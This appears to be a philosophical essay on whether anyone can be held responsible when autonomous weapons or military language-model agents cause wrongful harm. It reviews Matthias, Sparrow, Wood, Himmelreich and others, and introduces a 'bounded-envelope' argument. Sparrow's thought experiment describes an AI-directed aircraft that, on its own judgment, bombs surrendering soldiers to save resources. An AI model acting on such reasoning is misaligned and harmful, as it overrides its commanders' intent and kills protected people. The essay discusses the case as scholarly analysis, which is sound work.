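# Known Limits, Language-Model Agents and Responsibility for Autonomous Weapons

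## Responsibility gaps, autonomous weapons and language-model agents

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly bear responsibility for it. Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether such gaps exist. Much of the debate concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Philosophers who make no-gap arguments claim that some person or body is always responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon does. Some reason that whoever fields the weapon knows what it can do and accepts the risk. This reasoning is harder to apply to language-model agents, newer systems that plan and carry out tasks from instructions in ordinary language.

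### Matthias on learning machines

The term goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for what a learning machine does. He began with ordinary practice, in which the operator is responsible for the results if a machine runs as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine has a construction flaw. The operating manual separates these cases by describing what the machine will do in normal use. This lets the operator control the machine predictably, and she signals that she accepts responsibility by switching it on. The manual can also be unwritten common knowledge. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because everybody knows what a candle does, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because people don't expect candles to explode.

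Machines that learn upset this arrangement because they alter their own rules while in use, so neither maker nor user can predict what they will do. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the rover collected the data behind its choice only on Mars. His other examples include an office elevator that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that gallops to save its battery and runs into a small child. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

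Matthias set a high standard for prediction. Suppose a manufacturer knows that 97 percent of its elevators run within one percent of their best performance. For Matthias, such a figure does not settle who is responsible, because it does not rule out error. Yet the users of many older machines know little more than failure rates, and people still blame them for taking a bad risk. Matthias's cases leave open how much a person must be able to predict before blame is fair.

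### Control and knowledge

The responsibility at issue here is moral responsibility, which differs from merely causing something. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few would condemn her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would be a proper target of blame or punishment. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Rudy-Hiller, 2022) explains that philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for moral responsibility.

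Control is the power a person has over her own action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard notion, on which she has control only if she could have done something else. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a rover on Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician. With machines that run by themselves, it is difficult to say what a person must control, and much of the dispute is about when she must have that control. An officer who launches a weapon controls the launch, but may control nothing that the weapon does an hour later. Matthias held that responsibility also requires control over the later course of events. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as an extra demand and rejects it.

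The knowledge condition concerns what a person is aware of when she acts, including the consequences she foresees. Philosophers tend to analyze foresight as true belief rather than knowledge in a stricter sense, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. Ignorance is only sometimes an excuse. A driver who runs a red light and causes a crash is to blame even if she had never heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to learn it. The test is what the person foresaw or should have foreseen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends a no-gap view but allows that a gap may open where the consequences are unforeseeable.

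Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions for responsibility, though some make knowledge a component of control (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*). The two are hard to separate when machines are involved. The operator gains control from Matthias's manual by learning what the machine will do. If a user can't recall a machine after releasing it, her only control over the outcome comes from what she could foresee when she released it. This is why knowledge of a weapon's limits matters so much in the debate about war.

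### Sparrow's three candidates

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked readers to imagine an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The AI does this for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

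Sparrow believed that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He argued that respect for the enemy requires this, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rules on conduct in war must also bind someone. He granted that accidents happen in which nobody is at fault, but he objected to a weapon whose nature makes that the typical result.

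Blaming the programmer would be fair only if the design team had been negligent, and it may not have been. The makers may have warned buyers that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. A disclosed limitation thus shifts responsibility to the deployer (the commander or operator who decides to use a system in a particular operation), much as Matthias's manual does. Sparrow gave more weight to another reason, which is that a machine that learns from experience may make choices its makers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

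That leaves the commanding officer, whom armed forces themselves prefer to hold responsible. Sparrow agreed with them about many weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, accepts that risk, and is responsible for the deaths. The same reasoning would cover autonomous weapons if autonomy meant only that a weapon is hard to predict. But armies expect a smart weapon to hit the intended target more reliably than a dumb one, so more autonomy cannot simply mean less accuracy. In his view, the new weapons differ because they choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence the choice without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for it. Sparrow did not say where that point lies, and he admitted that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious". This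 is the least secure step in his argument, because a critic can accept everything he wrote about unpredictability and still maintain that an officer who knowingly takes the risk is responsible for it.

Sparrow argued that a machine could be held responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages or scrapping it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He doubted that machines would ever meet that standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and losing them in battle would matter as much as losing soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending them.

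Sparrow compared the use of autonomous weapons to the use of child soldiers. A child soldier makes real choices that the commander does not control, but is not a full moral agent who can answer for them. Sparrow thought autonomous weapons would be in the same position for the foreseeable future, so an army that fields them would be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to an officer, if the officer is punished for the machine's choices. Replies since then range from proposals for closing this responsibility gap to denials that it is a real problem, and *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) found no consensus among them.

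### What makes a weapon autonomous

Sparrow wrote about machines that did not exist, and the definitions now in use are less demanding. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same words, and adds that such weapons compare what their sensors detect, such as heat or shape, with a target profile that people set beforehand. No definition has international agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. But states agreed on basic elements of one in September 2026, ahead of a United Nations review conference in November, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

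People often describe the human as in, on or out of the loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack and attacking.

- *In the loop*: the weapon attacks only after a person has chosen the target or approved the attack. This roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class, in which an operator selects the individual targets or the specific group of targets.
- *On the loop*: the weapon can go through the whole cycle by itself, while a person watches and can stop it. The US definition counts these operator-supervised systems as autonomous, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.
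- *Out of the loop*: after activation no person takes part.

These are not settled legal categories, and one machine can move between them. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that the company's chief executive explained in 2023 that in practice the operator still makes the final call on each attack. US policy does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disputed officials who had cited such a rule. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not formally define the phrase.

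These definitions classify a weapon by the operator's part in picking the target, not by how sophisticated its software is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone of the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably qualifies as an autonomous weapon. A far more capable program that sifts intelligence and recommends a target to an officer does not qualify, so long as the officer decides. Just Security found it unclear how software that plans and executes multi-step actions would be classified, and the White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026. A system that falls outside the definitions can still raise Sparrow's problem. He described a fighter pilot who makes the final decision to fire, but whose display, run by an artificial intelligence, marks objects as friend or foe. Sparrow asked whether the pilot is still responsible for the death if the display is wrong.

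### How a language-model agent works

Language-model agents also belong in this discussion because much of their proposed military work comes before the shot. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. An agent is such a model run in a loop with tools and memory, so that it plans, acts, reads the result and acts again. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic 2026) describes how such agents could work on the battlefield. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a commander believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the agent, in plain words, to find out which.

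The model receives the instruction as text and produces a plan that breaks the task into smaller ones: locate the trucks, collect the camera footage, look for signs of the hostage. It then makes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that ordinary software carries out, such as a database search or a command to turn a camera. The result returns to the model as new input. If two of the cameras are blocked, the model can revise the plan and use another sensor. The cycle repeats until the output indicates that the task is complete or the agent refers a question to a person. A memory records earlier steps, such as which sensors proved unreliable, for use in later ones. In Davidovic's account, the agent connects traces of blue in three camera feeds with the hostage's clothing and returns a probable answer with its reasoning.

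Nobody programmed the agent to look for blue. Davidovic writes that designers of older command systems had to anticipate the conditions that mattered, such as an object crossing a perimeter or a battery running low, and code them before deployment. A commander could not tell such a system halfway through an operation that she now cared about a hostage. Unlike the rover in Matthias's examples, which became unpredictable because it kept learning on Mars, a language model ordinarily keeps the same internal settings while the agent works. The variety in the agent's behavior comes from the instructions, the results of tool calls and the plans the model builds from them.

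A fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself to its target after launch, also runs a loop. Its seeker takes a reading, its software compares the reading with a target profile, and its fins correct the course. But its designers fixed every part of that loop before launch. It is a narrow weapon, one built for a single kind of task with fixed sensors, effects and target criteria. A more ambitious design can still be narrow. Sparrow described a planned American munition, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, that would search an area of 33 square miles for certain military targets and choose among three warhead settings. An officer could write down in a few lines what it might do, including how it might go wrong. Sparrow thought that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

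No comparable list exists for an open-ended agent, a language-model agent whose tasks and intermediate steps nobody has fixed before deployment. Its deployer may know every tool it can call but not what it will use them for, or in what order, after it receives a new instruction or an unusual sensor reading. If the no-gap reply relies on knowing what a weapon can do, does it still hold for a system whose tasks are not fixed in advance?

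## How no-gap arguments depend on limits to what a weapon can do

The no-gap reply has several steps, and knowledge of a weapon's limits supports only some of them. It helps to have a name for the set of behaviors that a system could show in a given deployment, which is its envelope. If an army sends out a drone that attacks radar transmitters, the envelope includes destroying an enemy radar, finding nothing, and diving into a transmitter at a civilian airport. The argument then runs as follows:

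1. The deployer knows the system's envelope.
2. The envelope is limited.
3. The deployer is free not to field the system, so fielding it means accepting everything in the envelope.
4. Whoever accepts an envelope is responsible for any harmful behavior in it that occurs.
5. Therefore the deployer is responsible for any harm that the system does by behaving in one of these ways.

The first three claims together make up the bounded-envelope premise.

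This argument is a reconstruction. Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) comes closest to stating it, but it is more about control than responsibility and does not list the steps. Philosophers have written little about whether such an argument covers language-model agents.

The argument is about the deployer because acceptance has to be voluntary. A gunner who fires an unfamiliar missile on his commander's orders has not accepted its envelope in the way the commander has. The claim that acceptance brings responsibility is a moral principle, and it is plausible for ordinary tools. If a man burns garden waste on a windy day, knowing that sparks may reach his neighbor's fence, the neighbor can fairly hold him responsible for damage to the fence.

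Sparrow accepted this kind of reasoning for artillery but not for machines that choose their own targets. A defender of the argument would answer that the machine's choice makes no difference if the officer knew and accepted all the options.

The no-gap conclusion covers only harms within the weapon's known limits. If a missile blows up in its launcher because of a bad weld, the manufacturer may be responsible, as with Matthias's exploding candle. But a system might also do something harmful that its deployer had no reason to expect and that no manufacturing fault explains. The argument does not establish who is responsible in such a case, so its strength depends on how well the deployer understands what the system can do.

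Some no-gap arguments start from something other than the weapon's limits. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argued that the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels, so the creators of an autonomous weapon and its military and civilian superiors can be responsible for what it does. His argument also involves limits, because the hierarchy constrains autonomy. Other arguments appeal to the deployer's willingness to take a risk, or to a formal acceptance of responsibility, and may not require the weapon's limits to be known.

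### Wood on limits set before launch

Wood was responding to the common demand that autonomous weapons stay under "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he called on the British government to regulate these weapons, and he wanted people to control each individual attack. Wood argued that this version of the demand amounts to a ban on out-of-the-loop weapons. It would also forbid anti-missile systems already in service. It might even forbid ordinary weapons that spread several warheads over an area, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions when the warheads disperse.

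Wood proposes instead that people exercise control through decisions made before launch. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the policy loop, in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, in which the weapon executes them. Wood argues that people need to be in the policy loop but can be absent from the firing loop. He assumes throughout that armies act in good faith and try to obey the law.

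The most basic limits are physical. A machine that carries one grenade can't bring down a multi-story building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. A weapon without cameras for visible light can't pick out people by race. Makers can also program a weapon to switch itself off an hour after launch, and it will do so unless something malfunctions.

Limits on where and when a weapon is used require more judgment. Wood's main example is an autonomous anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. The deployer can still use it by making encounters with those vehicles unlikely, either by keeping it out of farming country or by launching it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out on their vehicles but enemy tanks are still in the field. Launching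 it near an active construction site would probably be unacceptable. Wood compares this to a soldier throwing a grenade into a building. A grenade can't discriminate at all, so the soldier has to consider beforehand whether it is acceptable to use one there.

The deployer also sets the weapon's criteria for picking targets. Where she expects no civilian machinery, she might let the anti-tank weapon attack anything loud and heavy that fits a certain profile. Where she expects both tanks and civilian machinery, she might add a camera, require a match from every sensor before the weapon fires, or load a list of markings that identify what it must never attack. A moving tank causes little vibration on soft ground, so she might turn off the seismic sensor there to avoid the risk that the weapon never fires. Wood thinks such settings make a weapon far more predictable even if some of its software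 is opaque. He admits they may still leave some chance of hitting civilians, as with every weapon.

Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armored vehicle in one square of the map. He sends the anti-tank weapon at night, knowing that it might still mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and it makes that mistake. For Wood, the weapon was under meaningful human control throughout, because the soldier intended to destroy tanks, knew that civilians might die, took precautions and went ahead. People who use a weapon this way remain "authors of all outcomes" that they bring about with it.

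This example contains every part of the bounded-envelope premise. The soldier knows about the bulldozer problem, has narrowed what the weapon might do, and sends it when he could have held it back. Wood adds that launching a weapon amounts to control only if the deployer is competent, which means knowing the system well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and to know which constraints would narrow them.

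### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood calls a system *will-extending* if it lets people carry out what they have decided, and *will-offloading* if it leads them to hand over the decision. The anti-tank weapon extends the soldier's will. Wood's main example of offloading is decision-support software, which sorts through more intelligence than analysts can assess and recommends what to do. Although the software can't fire anything and a person may make every final decision, Wood thinks it can create greater moral and legal hazards than an autonomous weapon.

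Wood's reason is that the deployer of an autonomous weapon has to think before the machine acts, while the user of decision-support software reacts to its recommendation. The deployer must think through the whole attack, including the targets, the possible bystanders and the limits to impose, because she can't change anything after launch. With decision-support software, people tend to trust the advice too much and to look for evidence that confirms it, and the first recommendation frames whatever they consider next. If they come to believe that the software judges better than they do, they may simply approve its output. Wood thinks they have then stopped acting as moral agents, although they still press the button.

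Wood considers the objection that a senior officer who introduces decision-support software seems to do the same thing as one who deploys a weapon. She too decides what results she wants, sets the parameters and tells her analysts to act on the output. Wood replies that the two cases differ in kind, because the people who receive the recommendations get their decisions from the software. This reply is not fully convincing, because it concerns the analysts rather than the officer. The analysts may have offloaded their judgment, but the officer may have planned as carefully as any deployer of an anti-tank weapon, and the no-gap argument could then apply to her. Wood allows that design and training affect whether such software helps or replaces judgment, and he describes his treatment of the distinction as a brief first look.

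A language-model agent can both extend a commander's will and replace her judgment. In Davidovic's hostage example, the agent carries out the commander's decision to search, but she may also rely on its answer about the truck when she orders a rescue or a strike. Even a complete list of what the agent might do would not settle whether she is still judging for herself. So on Wood's account, known limits may not be enough for control when a person acts on a system's advice.

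### Whether open-ended agents refute Wood

Wood grants that the programs in autonomous systems may be open-ended, but adds in a note that they ought not to be, because responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time. In another note, he calls it a crucial assumption that people have ultimate control over these programs, and excludes from his argument systems that can learn in the field. In his conclusion, he says such systems are likely among those that armies should not deploy at all.

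Neither restriction clearly excludes an open-ended agent. Wood's limits concern where and for how long a system operates, so a commander could confine an agent to one valley for one hour and still leave it free to choose its own tasks and steps. As for learning, the model inside an agent does not ordinarily learn during an operation, but the agent's memory affects its later plans. Anyone who objects to learning in the field because it makes a system behave differently from the one the army tested might object to memory for the same reason.

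The competence requirement is a bigger obstacle. Wood claims that a deployer keeps control and responsibility if she knows the system well enough and sets suitable limits. If she can't reasonably foresee what an open-ended agent will bring about, the agent does not extend her will, and Wood's argument does not apply to it. Because his claim is conditional, such agents would not refute it, but the argument would give no assurance that anyone is responsible for what they do.

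To refute Wood, a critic would need a case in which the deployer met all his conditions but was still not fairly responsible. Suppose the commander with the valley and the hour gives her agent only cameras and a map and tests it thoroughly, but the agent then contributes to a wrongful death through a series of steps nobody had thought of. Wood could say that she foresaw what mattered, that an agent with cameras might misidentify a truck, and that the exact steps leading to the error are irrelevant. The critic could say that those steps made the harm unforeseeable. They would be disagreeing about how detailed a deployer's knowledge has to be, which Wood's standard of reasonable foresight does not settle.

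Parts of Wood's article suggest that he would hold the deployer responsible even without much foresight. He writes that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and is using it with gross negligence. He also writes that people who use unpredictable systems still control them, much as soldiers control a fragmentation weapon without knowing where each fragment will go. He thinks unpredictability is more a sign of a possible breach of the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants than of a loss of control. On this reading, the deployer of an open-ended agent would be responsible, and might also be acting unlawfully.

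In both comparisons, the person knows what kind of harm he may cause but not exactly where it will fall. The man who fires into the air knows that bullets come down within a certain range and can kill whoever is underneath. The soldier knows what a fragment does and roughly how far it flies. These cases fit the bounded-envelope premise, but they don't show whether a deployer is responsible when he doesn't know the kind of harm either.

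### Himmelreich on control over risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gave an account of control that does not mention foresight. He argued in 2019 that a commander has control over something that matters morally whenever she can choose whether to send an autonomous weapon. On his definition, a person has control over whether an outcome *x* occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

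- if she gave the order, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give the order, *x* would not occur in any of them.

A commander controls an outcome *x* only if her order makes *x* more likely and *x* would not occur without it. If she tells a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, she controls whether the bombing happens. In Himmelreich's harder case, a commander tells a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no communication during the mission. The weapon finds and attacks a target. In a slightly different situation, the same order would have led to an attack on another target, or to none, so she does not control this particular attack. She does control the broader outcome that the weapon goes out and attacks some target or no target, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome.

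"Some target or no target" is true whatever anybody does, so the definition depends on the rest of the description, which is that the weapon has gone out. The commander controls whether people in the region face a risk from the weapon.

Three claims conflict: the commander does not control the particular attack, responsibility requires control, and she seems responsible for that attack. Some philosophers would deny that she lacks control, because they define control less strictly. Others would deny that responsibility requires control, because they think people can be responsible for results that depend on luck. Himmelreich denies that she is responsible for the particular attack. He holds her responsible for taking the risk, and thinks this preserves most of what people mean when they call her responsible for the deaths.

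He supports this with the example of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer controls only whether one of them dies, not which one, and this is no excuse. A commander may have better intentions than the killer, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous rescue in which the injured climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing blameworthy but still has to answer for the decision. Responsibility in Himmelreich's sense may be no more than this duty to explain oneself and perhaps to apologize. A no-gap argument that establishes only this duty would not show that anyone deserves punishment.

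Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy a weapon, which matches the reconstructed argument. He offers the claim as a step toward a general view of how superiors can be responsible. But he sets the knowledge condition aside for most of his discussion, and only near the end gives brief reasons to think commanders are likely to meet it. He argues that anyone can foresee mistakes, because no soldier or weapon identifies targets perfectly, and that armies will test their weapons and tell commanders how likely malfunctions are. He also thinks the standard of foresight rises with the stakes.

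His definition of control applies to any system that needs an order to start. An officer who throws an unmarked switch has control, in this sense, over whether the consequences occur, whatever they turn out to be. If the switch opens a dam and floods a village, people may well blame her for throwing a switch she did not understand, but it would be odd to say that she had accepted the flood.

The bounded-envelope premise adds the missing requirement that the deployer know which outcomes her order might lead to, so that she can weigh them before she gives it. She needs little knowledge to do this for the patrolling weapon, because nearly all the harm it can do consists of attacking the wrong target. If a system can do many kinds of things, a general warning that mistakes will happen gives her much less to weigh. Himmelreich left open how improbable an event can be and still belong to the outcome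 the commander controls. Defenders of the bounded-envelope premise need to answer the same question, since no deployer considers every remote possibility.

### Tracking, tracing and the thermostat

The limits on what a weapon can do may be known, and the weapon can still fail to respond to things that matter morally, such as an attempt to surrender. Some philosophers therefore ask more of a weapon than predictability. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if it results from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to go outside and help someone, yet be unable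 to do it, so his decision process does not respond to reasons in the required way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to decision processes that include machines.

Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The response must be robust, so a system that gets the right answer by luck does not qualify. A system that meets the condition would detect children at the target if they were there and would not report them if they were not. If the facts gave the people behind the system a reason to call off the attack, its behavior would change accordingly. Their example of failure is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, and so would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The relevant reasons may belong to the operator or to designers, legislators or other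 people connected with the system.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately react to her, for instance with blame, because of what it does. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Another example is a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't predict the result, but she knows she is relying on chance and has to accept that others will hold her accountable. The coin toss is a bounded case too, since she knows both possible results and has decided what each will mean.

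Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robotic weapons of their time failed the tracking condition. In their view, these weapons could not follow the reasoning about necessity, proportionality and the status of civilians that international law requires, and were not flexible enough for a changing battlefield. If control requires tracking, and responsibility requires control, then the no-gap argument fails even if the deployer knows and accepts everything in such a weapon's envelope.

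Wood replied with the example of a thermostat that he sets to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and that heats or cools his office as he intended. A colleague is coming whose medical condition means a cold room might make him ill, so Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat doesn't register that reason, yet it remains under Wood's control. To meet the objection that a thermostat is merely automatic, he imagines one that senses how warm he feels and uses machine learning to improve its estimates. On the day of the visit he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague is harmed. Wood thinks that the thermostat is still under his control and that the failure is his own, perhaps because he forgot. He argues that international law likewise does not require weapons to track reasons, because nobody expects weapons to make decisions.

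The reply succeeds against the idea that every device must itself respond to every moral reason. But the example is persuasive largely because a thermostat can do so little. Whatever the improved version infers about its owner, it can only make the room warmer or cooler, and he knows that when he sets it. It even appears to learn in use, which Wood rules out for weapons, but the learning seems harmless because the range of results stays small. The thermostat therefore supports the claim that people can control a system that doesn't track their reasons, but only for systems whose envelope is narrow and known to those people.

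The two sides are also closer than Wood's criticism suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They conclude that she controls the weapon and is clearly culpable, since it responds to her bad reasons. They also accept that people can meet the tracking condition by changing the environment. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane. Wood's deployer does much the same when she keeps the anti-tank weapon away from farms.

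They still differ over changes that happen after launch. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, Enemark discussed the Harpy, a drone that hunts radars within set geographical boundaries and for a set time. Enemark thought that even with these limits it might not be under meaningful human control, because people could come close to the radar unexpectedly and the drone is apparently not designed to call off the attack. Wood could accept this and answer that a competent deployer knows it beforehand, and can easily include killing someone near the radar in a list of what the Harpy might do. Enemark's objection is a strong reason to restrict where armies use the Harpy, but it does not show that nobody is responsible for such a death.

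Tracing bears more directly on responsibility, and it requires knowledge much like that required by the bounded-envelope premise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could easily meet this requirement, and imposing it does not ensure that they can. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general must consider before using autonomous weapons, including the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well trained its operators are.

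Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how a gap could open around a weapon whose makers know its limits well. The programmers understand the limits but do not feel responsible for the weapon's use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. As a result, no one both understands the limits and feels responsible for the weapon's behavior. In the terms of the reconstructed argument, the envelope is limited and somebody knows it, but the commanders have accepted a different envelope from the weapon's actual one.

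A defender of the no-gap view could reply that the commanders should have learned more, or that whoever failed to train them is responsible. Either reply may be right, but both rely on what people should have known. The bounded-envelope premise concerns what the deployer actually knows, and it is false in this case even though the weapon is narrow.

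## What it means for possible behaviors to be known and bounded

Commanders who overestimate a weapon don't know its envelope, but a person can also know an envelope in one way and not in another. A gunner may know how far his shells fly but not how often they miss. A programmer may be able to list every command a program accepts but not know what damage those commands could do. So the bounded-envelope premise may be true of a system in one sense and false in another.

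### Four questions about an envelope

Let *B* be a system's envelope, where a behavior is everything the system does from the moment someone activates it until it stops. Some behaviors are more likely than others. A probability distribution over *B* assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each group of behaviors, and assigns 1 to *B* as a whole. Someone who asks whether the deployer knows *B*, and whether *B* is limited, may have any of four questions in mind:

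1. *Is* B *finite?* It is if it has exactly *n* members for some whole number *n*.
2. *Does* B *have a boundary that the deployer can describe?* It does if she can state a condition that every behavior in *B* meets, and can tell whether a given behavior meets it.
3. *Can she judge the harm?* She can if she is able to sort the behaviors in *B* into a few kinds and say, for each kind, what sort of harm it might do, to whom, and how bad it could be.
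4. *Does she know how likely the harmful behaviors are?* She does if she knows, at least roughly, what probability the distribution assigns to each harmful kind.

A deployer can describe the limits of a system's behavior and still misjudge the harm it could do. Phalanx and Goalkeeper are automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* explains that a person has to activate them, after which they attack whatever fits a preset profile, such as a certain range of speeds and angles of approach. The operators set the limits, so they can state precisely what the guns will fire at. But the guns will also destroy a friendly target that fits the profile, so an operator who thinks of the profile as "enemy missiles" misjudges the danger even if they know the exact settings.

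### Why counting does not help

An artillery shell can land at infinitely many points, but the gunner knows the area in which it will almost certainly fall and what it does to people nearby. Since a difference of a millimeter doesn't matter, the gunner could divide the ground into squares and count those instead, but the count would depend on the size of the squares. A square kilometer contains a million squares one meter across or a trillion squares one millimeter across, and the shell is equally dangerous whichever size he uses.

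A language-model agent that picks one of 20 tools at each step and stops after 12 steps can go through 20^12 sequences, or about 4.1 × 10^15. This set is finite, and a deployer can state its boundary exactly, but a person who checked one sequence every second would need about 130 million years to finish. The count also leaves out what the agent writes when it uses a tool, so a database search for a truck and a search for a school count as the same step, although one may matter far more to the people concerned.

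A large number of sequences is not dangerous in itself. If all 20 tools return weather reports and the agent can do nothing else, the deployer doesn't need to check any of the sequences. If a system has one button and the button fires a missile, *B* may have only two members, but she should think carefully about the one in which the missile is fired. Testing a sample of the agent's sequences can help her estimate how often it fails, but she can't infer from the number of sequences what a failure would do.

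### Behaviors and effects

The harm a system does depends on its surroundings as well as its behavior. Wood discusses behaviors and effects without separating them. He writes of narrowing a weapon's "action-outputs", meaning what the machine does, and also its "outcome set", which seems to mean what happens as a result. He does grant that people never fully control outcomes, and at most control the actions and processes they set in motion.

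The effect *e* depends on both the behavior *b* and the situation *s*, so *e* = *f*(*b*, *s*). If Wood's anti-tank weapon fires at a loud, heavy vehicle, the effect is a destroyed tank in one situation and a dead construction worker in another. A deployer can reduce the possible harm by changing either *b* or *s*. A shut-off timer removes behaviors from *B*, while a night launch leaves *B* mostly unchanged but changes the situations the weapon is likely to encounter.

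A narrow range of behaviors can have a wide range of effects. Suppose an agent can only send a patrol one of two messages, "truck clear" or "truck hostile". The effects depend on who reads the message, what weapons they have and whether they check it. A wide range of behaviors can also have a narrow range of effects, as with Wood's learning thermostat. Since the no-gap argument concerns responsibility for harm, the deployer has to know enough about *f*, and about the situations she expects, to infer the system's possible effects from its behavior.

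### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Decision theory, the study of how people choose or ought to choose, has terms for what a deployer may not know. *Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (Rakow, 2010) reports that writers commonly credit the economist Frank Knight with the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which he drew in a 1921 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* defines a decision under risk as one in which a person knows, or firmly believes she knows, the objective probabilities of everything that bears on the success of her actions. In a decision under uncertainty, she neither knows these probabilities nor firmly believes she does.

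A roulette player decides under risk, since each number on a European wheel has a 1 in 37 chance. Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, contrasts this with entering a jungle that may contain unknown dangers. He thinks real decisions are usually more like the jungle, and that advisers often proceed as if they had reasonably reliable odds for every outcome. A deployer usually knows more about her weapon than a traveler knows about an unexplored jungle, but she doesn't have roulette-like odds for what the enemy and bystanders will do.

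Some theorists doubt that the distinction is useful, because a person can always supply her own estimate of the odds, and *Risk and uncertainty* asks whether it makes sense at all. In the standard theories of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, probabilities are the decision maker's own degrees of belief, and rationality requires only that they be consistent. Consistency doesn't give the deployer knowledge of the odds. Someone could be nearly certain that the moon is made of green cheese and still have consistent beliefs, as long as she also distrusted the evidence against it. A commander who writes "2 percent" beside a possible accident has stated an opinion, which may or may not rest on good evidence.

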